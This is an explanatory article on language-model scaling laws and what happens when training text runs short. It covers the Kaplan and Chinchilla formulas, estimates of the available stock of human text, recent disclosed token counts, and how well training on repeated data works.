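# Scaling Laws for Language Models After Training Data Runs Short, and the Proposed Alternatives

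## What scaling laws predict and where data enters them

A scaling law for language models is a formula that uses a model's size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training to forecast how well it will predict text. Researchers derive these formulas by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. Since 2020, developers have used the formulas to decide how large a model to build and how much text to gather for it. The forecasts assume that text and computation can both grow, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that training compute increasingly outruns the supply of high-quality data. How much this shortage matters depends on where data enters the formulas.

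Pre-training is the first stage in building a language model. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the phase in which a model learns grammar, meaning and broad knowledge of the world from a very large body of text, most commonly by predicting the next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and training changes them slightly with each batch of text so that the actual next token receives a higher probability.

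Developers evaluate a model on text held out of training. For each token in that text, they compute the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The average is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, measured in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the correct token typically receives a probability of about 13.5 percent. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. Here it is about 7.4, equivalent to drawing the next token from 7.4 equally likely candidates.

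The third quantity is training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it by counting the operations per token. Passing one token through a network of N parameters takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND.

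### From larger models to more text

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages. They found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two inputs was limiting the model. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the loss by the same factor. The exponents were small, and the factor for parameters was 0.95. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the result was influential because the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones.

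Kaplan and colleagues also used these experiments to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. Under that rule, a thousandfold increase in compute requires only six or seven times as much text, so a shortage of text seems remote. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens.

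Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a single equation to all the runs. The best size grew with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion.

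Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made at each step and which developers normally lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. Partway through such a run, a model's loss is higher than it would be on a schedule built for a shorter run, so training on less data looked worse than it is. This contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the trend as models grew.

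They then tested their forecast by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for training compute-optimal models, which are models whose split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for their training compute.

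The correction made text a serious constraint. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, a thousandfold increase in compute requires about 32 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that compute-optimal training would require 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 216 trillion tokens for one with 10 trillion parameters.

### The formula and the best split of compute

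The single equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, often called the Chinchilla law, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants that come from the fit.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of training can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, which cannot represent every pattern in the text. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The first penalty shrinks toward zero as N grows, and the second as D grows. The two are separate terms in a sum, so extra parameters do not reduce the data penalty.

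The compute-optimal split follows from a short calculation. With C fixed, D = C/(6N), so a larger model must train on less text. Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties stand in the ratio β to α. The exponents are of similar size, so a compute-optimal model loses about as much to its limited size as to its limited data. Solving for N and D gives

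N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every budget.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the equation published in the original Chinchilla paper implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the paper's other two methods agreed with that ratio. They recovered 245 of the training runs from a figure in the paper, reading each loss from the color of its dot, and fitted the equation again. They found that the published exponents had too few decimals and that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution, which the original team confirmed. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives a model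 of roughly 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very close to Chinchilla.

### The loss that remains when text is fixed

If D cannot grow, building larger models still shrinks A/N^α, but the loss approaches a floor of E + B/D^β. Kaplan and colleagues had already reported the same behavior using a different equation. They found that returns diminish when either model size or the amount of data is held fixed while the other grows.

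Unlimited fresh text of the same kind could therefore lower a very large model's loss by at most B/D^β. At 15 trillion tokens, this term is 410.7/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.28, or 0.084 nats, with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, and 0.032 nats with the refitted constants.

| Constants | E | B | β | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Floor, E + B/D^β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 1.774 |
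| Hoffmann and colleagues, more decimals | 1.6934 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 1.766 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main refit | 1.8172 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 1.849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, five outliers included | 1.89 | 12,530 | 0.452 | 0.014 | 1.904 |

The last row uses the same reconstructed runs as the row above it but keeps five unusual ones, which had very little text for their size. Including them more than halves the estimate of what further text could add. The rows differ because the fit has to split the observed loss between E, which nothing can reduce, and a data term, which more text could reduce, and runs on modest amounts of text do not determine that split precisely. The reconstruction also adds noise, since each loss can be read from the color scale only to within about 0.01. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the largest amount of text in the reconstructed set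 as 318 billion tokens, so an estimate at 15 trillion extrapolates by a factor of 47.

Removing the data term entirely would lower the loss by a few hundredths of a nat, which would reduce perplexity by about 8 percent on the printed constants and 3 percent on the refitted ones. This is about as large as the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, which is about 0.05 nats on the original constants (with the extra decimals) and 0.03 on the refitted ones. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, and the field regarded that improvement as important. However, a similar reduction in loss may not produce the same benchmark gain when the loss is already lower.

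The floor also takes effect gradually. With the refitted constants, 15 trillion tokens are compute-optimal for a model of about 900 billion parameters, and each penalty is then a little over 0.03 nats. If a developer multiplied compute by 100 and spent all of it on parameters, the loss would fall by about 0.026 nats. With enough new text to keep the split optimal, it would fall by 0.036. After that, enlarging the model without adding text would reduce the loss by less than 0.01 more, however large the model became, while increasing both would keep reducing it. A developer in this position is data-constrained, meaning that the supply of text, rather than compute, is now the limit.

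### Why developers train past the optimum

The 20-to-1 rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterward. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, and this adds up when the model serves millions of users. Developers therefore often choose a smaller model and train it on far more text than the rule suggests, a practice called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes overtraining as a deliberate way to get a small model that takes little compute to run, and contrasts it with the training of GPT-3 and Gopher, which used only one or two tokens per parameter.

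Under the refitted formula, a training budget of about 7 × 10^23 operations is best spent on a model of 81 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The same compute could train a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.02 for the smaller model, compared with 1.97 for the larger one, but the smaller model needs only a tenth as much compute to generate each token. That can be a worthwhile trade for a heavily used product, especially if its answers are long. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) credits Sardana and colleagues with accounting for inference when calculating the best model size, and Gadre and colleagues with examining how well the laws predict loss for severely overtrained models.

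A model moderately larger or smaller than the optimal size needs little extra compute to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the increase is only 20 percent for models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size.

Overtraining uses ten times as much text in the example for the same training compute, so developers who want small models run out of text sooner. Developers who have already run out but still have spare compute have the opposite incentive, to train larger models with fewer tokens per parameter, which then need more compute every time they run.

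### What the curves take for granted

No accepted theory yields the Chinchilla law. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they lacked a solid theoretical understanding of their own earlier laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the Chinchilla formula has no theoretical basis and fits poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods. It recommends replacing the formula with a neural network that learns the relation between size, data and loss directly.

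Kaplan and colleagues' law for data shows that a curve can fit well and still extrapolate badly. It has no constant E, so it would let loss fall to zero. At 15 trillion tokens it gives about 1.13 nats, well below the 1.7 nats that the researchers tentatively suggested as the unpredictability of text. They knew that the trends had to level off. Their laws for compute and data contradicted each other at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the laws to break down at or before that point. The compute at that point is about 1.5 times what DeepMind used to train Gopher within two years of the paper.

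Adding E fixes that fault, but versions of the formula that fit the same runs about equally well can still disagree widely when extended to more compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for all the versions that matched the runs at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They then extended these versions to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The versions disagreed about the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Part of the spread came from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit. But better fitting does not remove the problem, because in an artificial example, two versions within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

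Scaling laws' advice on how to balance parameters and tokens has held up better than their forecasts of loss. Besiroglu and colleagues note that other groups have confirmed that the two should grow at roughly equal rates. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which analyzes the Chinchilla runs with exponents fixed in advance, also finds that the best model size grows as about C^0.51. The ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain, since that analysis gives 36 and the refit gives 20. Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 consistent with their fit for runs of 10^26 operations or more.

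The law makes two further assumptions that matter when text runs short. The first is that the model sees each of the D tokens only once. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one full pass through their collection, and Lovelace and colleagues stress that the law treats each token as unique, so it must be amended before it can describe training on repeated text. The second is that additional text resembles the text already used. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar proportions when they trained on a different web collection and on computer code, which suggests that the form of the law holds across kinds of text, though its constants may differ. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. A developer who has used up the good text and turns to worse text is no longer on the original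 curve, and D doesn't reflect the change because it measures only the quantity of text.

### Three questions about continued scaling

People who say that scaling has stopped working may mean different things. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on the subject, separates three questions: whether the law relating compute to loss still holds, whether pre-training compute is still growing as fast as before, and whether a lower loss is worth the resources it takes.

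In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord describes himself as generally neutral on whether the pre-training scaling laws will continue to hold, and argues that adding more processors could stop being worthwhile even if they do.

Growth in compute depends on money, chips and electricity. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), one of Ord's essays, puts the increase at about 70 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the next model gets only a few times more compute than the last, it will improve less. The scaling law predicts this smaller improvement, though outsiders may mistake it for a failure of the law.

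Ord is most critical of how much compute it takes to lower the loss. On Kaplan and colleagues' figures, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. That number depends on measuring loss from zero. If some of the loss is unavoidable, the part worth tracking is the loss above E. The refitted Chinchilla constants imply that this part halves with every 50-fold increase in compute, provided that the amount of text grows too. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than a million-fold. Loss also doesn't measure usefulness. Ord grants that the financial return may rise much faster than any technical score, in which case very poor returns in loss could still justify the spending. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year, which could suggest that more compute produces more revenue. Ord doubts this and thinks it more likely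 that rising revenue pays for the compute.

Even if the Chinchilla law holds exactly and compute keeps growing, each new model could improve less than the last once the amount of training data, D, stops growing. Ord expects developers to keep dividing compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use, perhaps in the ratio 3:1:2, and expects pre-training's share to decline as high-quality text runs out.

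## How much text exists and when training would use it up

Developers "run out" of text when new, useful text arrives too slowly to supply the next, larger training run, even though the text they have already used remains available. Predicting when this will happen requires estimates of how much usable text exists and how much future runs will need.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Later papers still cite this estimate. "Effective" means that the team discounted poor text and allowed for training on good text more than once. They gave an 80 percent chance that language models would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The forecast dates from June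 2024, so it can now be checked against more than two years of training runs.

### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index as a stand-in for the size of the web, because nobody holds a full copy of the web. They chose 100 words, measured how common each one is in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on 1 percent of sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

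An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. At four bytes per token, 250 billion such pages come to roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in each input, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. *The Life of a Token* (2026) equates one petabyte of cleaned text with 250 trillion tokens, at the same four bytes per token, so all the text on the indexed web would take up about two petabytes.

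As a check, the team also estimated how much text people produce. They calculated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled this figure by the number of internet users in each year, and added up the years. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, which they treated as an upper bound because it includes pages that search engines cannot reach.

Much of this text is of little use for training. In filtering experiments, a carefully cleaned web collection could beat hand-picked sources, and in one case the best results came from a tenth of the raw text. The team concluded that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the usable share by two to five, because training on the same text a few times is nearly as useful as training on an equal amount of new text.

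If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens passes the filter, about 100 trillion remain, and three passes over them give the headline figure of 300 trillion. Unique data therefore makes up about a third of this effective stock.

The same group had forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They counted about 10 trillion tokens, half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Evidence that filtered web text works as well as curated text raised the estimate fivefold, and evidence on repetition raised it again. Both revisions came from learning how to make more use of existing text, so another change in technique could move the date again.

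### When demand would meet supply

To forecast demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extended the past trend in training set size, which grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and if growth continued at that rate, a single training run would use more than 1,000 trillion by the end of the decade.

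The other projection started from compute. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run of C operations needs this many tokens:

D = √(20C/6)

The team applied this formula to a separate forecast of the largest training runs, in which growth slows after about 2030 because of limits on money, chips and electricity. When they weighted the two projections equally, the median date at which demand reaches the stock was 2028. The largest run would then use about 5 × 10^28 operations and, by the formula, 408 trillion tokens, roughly the effective stock projected for that year.

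Overtraining brings forward the date when training would use up the available text. A model trained on five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues found that this would move the date to 2027, and that overtraining by a factor of 100 would move it to 2025. But developers had gone that far only with small models. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of nearly 100, but the 70-billion-parameter version by only about 10.

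Models could keep improving for a while after training has used the whole stock. With the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, making models larger could still match the gains from up to 100 times more compute under normal scaling before the loss levels off.

The forecast spans only six years, even though the stock estimate spans a factor of ten, because demand grows quickly. When demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, a stock ten times larger lasts only about 2.6 years longer.

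### How fast text and compute grow

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while pre-training compute quadruples. At those rates, the amount of text needed for compute-optimal training would double every year. After five years it would be 32 times as large, while the web would hold only 16 percent more text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the same mismatch and expect developers to make several passes over a fixed collection of text as compute keeps growing.

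Both papers cite the Epoch work for these trends, so they do not confirm it independently. The figure of 3 percent is also uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0 to 10 percent because the evidence conflicts. The number of internet users grows by 2 to 4 percent a year, yet Google's index showed no clear growth over a decade, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. Between 2 and 16 percent of links break each year. Total internet traffic grew 24 percent in 2016, but most of that was people consuming material rather than writing it.

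The web's exact growth rate hardly affects the forecast. After a decade, a web growing by 20 percent a year would hold 2.4 times as much text as one growing by 10 percent, which would cover one more year of growth in demand.

### What developers have disclosed since 2024

OpenAI and Google did not report how much text they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so most public figures come from developers who release their models for others to run. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the figures for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Most of the others are in developers' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists 32 trillion and 33 trillion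 tokens for the two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | |
| Solar Open | 2026 | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 32–33 trillion | |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | More than 15 trillion by other tokenizers |
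| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion | Images as well as text, some of it repeated |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion synthetic tokens |

These counts are not strictly comparable. Motif's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can merge several words into one token, so it produces fewer tokens from the same text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used seven text-only tokens for every token of mixed text and images, so about 39 trillion of its tokens were plain text. Nearly half of the K2-Horizon total is synthetic data, meaning text written or rewritten by a model. The amount of human-written text used in training has therefore grown more slowly than the totals.

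The largest disclosed token count tripled between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in a little over two years. That is growth of about 1.6 times a year, well below the historical rate of 2.4. Starting from 45 trillion tokens, the count would reach 300 trillion in late 2028 at the faster rate and in about 2030 at the slower one. Both dates fall within the range forecast in 2024. The largest training runs may already use more tokens than the disclosed counts show, since the companies that conduct them publish the least.

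### Nesov's calculation

Nesov reached an earlier date by starting from the hardware. The largest training site expected in 2026, built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which together could perform about 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in three and a half months, around 200 times Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.

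At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula above gives 115 trillion tokens for such a run, with a model of 5.8 trillion parameters. But Nesov doubts that 20 is still the right ratio. Meta measured an optimum of about 40 when preparing the largest Llama 3 model. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One study found that a model using one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter. Together, these two changes raise the ratio to 240, which is 12 times higher. Because the amount of text grows with the square root of the ratio, the run would need about 3.5 times as much text, or 400 trillion tokens.

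| Training run | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 operations | 20 | 115 trillion |
| 4 × 10^27 operations | 120 | 280 trillion |
| 4 × 10^27 operations | 240 | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 operations | 20 | 408 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 operations | 240 | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov considers the 2026 run nearly feasible. Five passes over the 40 trillion tokens used for Llama 4 Scout would supply 200 trillion, and a less sparse model, with a ratio of 120, would need six passes over 46 trillion. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which Nesov places in 2028 or 2029, would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens. Nesov expects that much repetition to work poorly, and a developer would probably use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

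Nesov and the Epoch team expect a training run of the same size at about the same time, but they disagree about how much text it would need because they assume different ratios of tokens to parameters. The ratio of 240 is the least certain number in the calculation. It starts from 40, the top of the range of 4 to 40 that Besiroglu and colleagues considered consistent with their fit for very large runs. Starting from 4 instead would reduce the 2026 requirement from 400 trillion tokens to about 126 trillion. However, developers often overtrain models at ratios well above 240. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter.

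### If compute slows as well

Nesov also argues that compute cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Between 2022 and 2026, the largest training systems became about 160 times faster, or 3.55 times a year. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.4 times a year, and larger budgets account for the rest. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. On the same trend, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would probably be unaffordable unless AI were far more capable by then.

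Once budgets stop rising, growth falls to 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050. One reader replied that this ignores growth in chip production and estimated the later rate at 1.56 times a year, which is still a marked slowdown. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts Epoch's estimates, shows exponential growth in the largest training runs up to August 2026. This is consistent with Nesov's account, in which the slowdown starts in 2027 at the earliest.

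Slower growth in compute would ease the shortage of text but not end it. If compute grew 1.4 times a year, compute-optimal training would need about 18 percent more text each year, which is still several times the web's estimated growth rate.

### Text that developers cannot or do not use

Epoch's count is based on the pages in Google's index and doesn't subtract pages whose owners refuse to let AI companies use them. A publisher can allow a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, but block an AI company's, or it can put its archive behind a paywall and sell access. The South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, reports that much of the unused text is either under tight copyright restrictions or expensive, and cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as a sign of the conflict. Some developers already pay for text; DeepSeek, for example, lists licensed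 third-party data alongside public web pages as a source for pre-training. It is unclear how many tokens these restrictions remove. They probably affect new text more than old, because archives such as Common Crawl already hold copies of many older pages.

Duplicates reduce the stock further, even when they aren't word-for-word copies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers removed low-quality machine translations and text from weaker models because it mostly restates existing information. They call this "implicit duplication" and warn that it may do harm over a long training run. A reader of Nesov's essay asked whether human text at this scale is also repetitive. Descriptions of 10,000 churches may teach a model little more about analyzing a building than the first few did. Another reader answered that the world contains a great many rare things, so even a text with no new ideas gives the model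 another example of something rare in its training data. Both can be right, because extra text may add almost nothing on common subjects and still help with rare ones.

The supply of new public writing may also be shrinking in places. One example is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. According to 爱范儿's Chinese report *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), monthly questions there fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after the release of ChatGPT, as programmers turned to AI instead. A study of 24,304 active contributors found that the most skilled and reputable were the most likely to leave. Epoch's check on the size of the web assumed that each internet user keeps writing the same amount. The decline of one site is not enough to refute that assumption, but Stack Overflow was an unusually rich source of explained solutions.

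Some kinds of text also run short long before others. The Solar Open project generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text partly because good Korean text is scarce compared with English.

Libraries add relatively little text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes about 1.08 million volumes from Harvard's library, containing about 0.25 trillion tokens. Matching the training set of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take about 190 million such volumes. People could in principle be paid to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

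The largest unused source of text is private content on closed social media platforms and messaging services. The same researchers estimated that the platforms and the messaging services each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, although they considered the estimate for the platforms accurate only to within a factor of ten. Training on this text would violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Several competing companies control it, and the researchers expected social media posts to be of lower quality than ordinary web pages. They calculated that even obtaining all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

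## Training on the same text several times

Developers who run short of new text can train again on the text they already have, and each full pass through the data is called an epoch. Before 2023, most large language models were trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already assumes about three epochs, so how well repetition works affects when the shortage begins as well as what developers can do after it.

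### Four epochs are nearly as good as new text

The standard reference is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2023. The researchers trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they held the model and the compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. The largest model in this set had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. When it made four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens, its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher than when every token was new. Scores on 19 language tasks, measured on a 4.2-billion-parameter model, also did not differ significantly up to about four epochs. At 44 epochs, however, the loss began to rise partway through training.

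To describe the declining value of repeats, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens, D, in the Chinchilla law with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

D′ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens. R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs mean R = 3. R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4, that sets how quickly repeats lose value. For four epochs, R/R* is 0.195 and e^(−0.195) is 0.823, so D′ = U(1 + 15.4 × (1 − 0.823)), or about 3.7U.

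| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Under this formula, another pass over the text after R repeats adds e^(−R/R*) times as much effective data as the same amount of new text would. The second epoch adds almost as much as new text, while another pass after 15 repeats adds about 38 percent as much. Training for 40 epochs instead of 16 takes 2.5 times as much compute but yields 43 percent more effective data.

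The same researchers applied a similar discount to parameters. A model larger than the compute-optimal size for its unique data has "excess" parameters, and in their fit these lose value faster than repeated tokens. They therefore advised developers with a fixed body of text to spend extra compute on both more epochs and a larger model, but to increase epochs slightly faster. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientific text, was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. They calculated that training a 40-billion-parameter model for 12.75 epochs would have used the same compute better.

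*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested its advice to train a smaller model for more epochs. It compared two models, each trained on 25 billion unique tokens with 9.3 × 10^21 operations. The larger had 8.7 billion parameters and trained for 7.1 epochs, as the Chinchilla law recommends if repeated text counts as new. It reached a loss of 2.376. The smaller, with 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs, reached a lower loss of 2.359.

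### When another pass does harm

The effective-data formula assumes that an extra epoch may be useless but is never harmful. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to overfit. It learns details of that text that do not carry over to new text, and its loss on held-out text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this but deliberately left it out of the formula. They argued that a developer can stop training before the loss rises or choose a smaller model, and that better regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting) might prevent the problem. They also removed most of the affected runs before fitting the formula.

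That is a reasonable choice for estimating the best loss a body of text can give. It works less well for choosing between a larger model and more epochs, because larger models overfit sooner. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the rest as if every repeated token were new. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the gap widened with more repeats, larger models and less unique text. Their simplest correction adds one term to the law:

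L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·(N/U)

Repeated tokens count in full toward the data term, and the last term adds a penalty for overfitting. The coefficient P was 0.023 with ordinary training settings. For a model that processes 20 tokens per parameter, four epochs give an N/U of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.023 × 3 × 0.2, or 0.014 nats. Sixteen epochs give an N/U of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.28 nats. The term is therefore consistent with the finding that four epochs do little harm, and it also allows the loss to rise when the text is repeated many more times.

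In a more flexible version, P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ, the penalty grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats. With the fitted exponents (δ of about 1.7 and κ of about 1.3), doubling the repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5. This version accounts for 99 percent of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 95 percent for the one-coefficient version and 58 percent for the effective-data formula. The penalty also fits the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula does, though the comparison includes some runs that they excluded as outliers.

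Under this law, the best number of epochs for a fixed amount of text rises with compute at first and then falls, so that past a certain compute budget it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the configuration that each law predicts to be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations.

| Law used to choose the configuration | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
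|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The gap between the last two rows is about 0.09 nats, a large difference for the same text and training compute, although the better model takes more than twice as much compute to run. With half the training compute, the three perplexities were closer together, at 18.95, 18.65 and 18.48, so the choice matters mainly when compute is plentiful relative to text.

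Larger models do not remove the limit either. With 250 million unique tokens, the best configuration for 5 × 10^18 operations reached a perplexity of 22.91. Using twice the compute to train a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs gave a slightly worse perplexity of 23.13. Strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, cuts P by about 70 percent, and extra compute then improves results again.

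### Why the two papers' advice conflicts

One paper favors smaller models trained for more epochs, and the other favors larger models trained for fewer. Lovelace and colleagues trace this conflict to the constants of the basic Chinchilla law, which underlies the effective-data formula. Muennighoff and colleagues took those constants from runs by Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own runs. The earlier runs used the same web collection but a different tokenizer and different training code.

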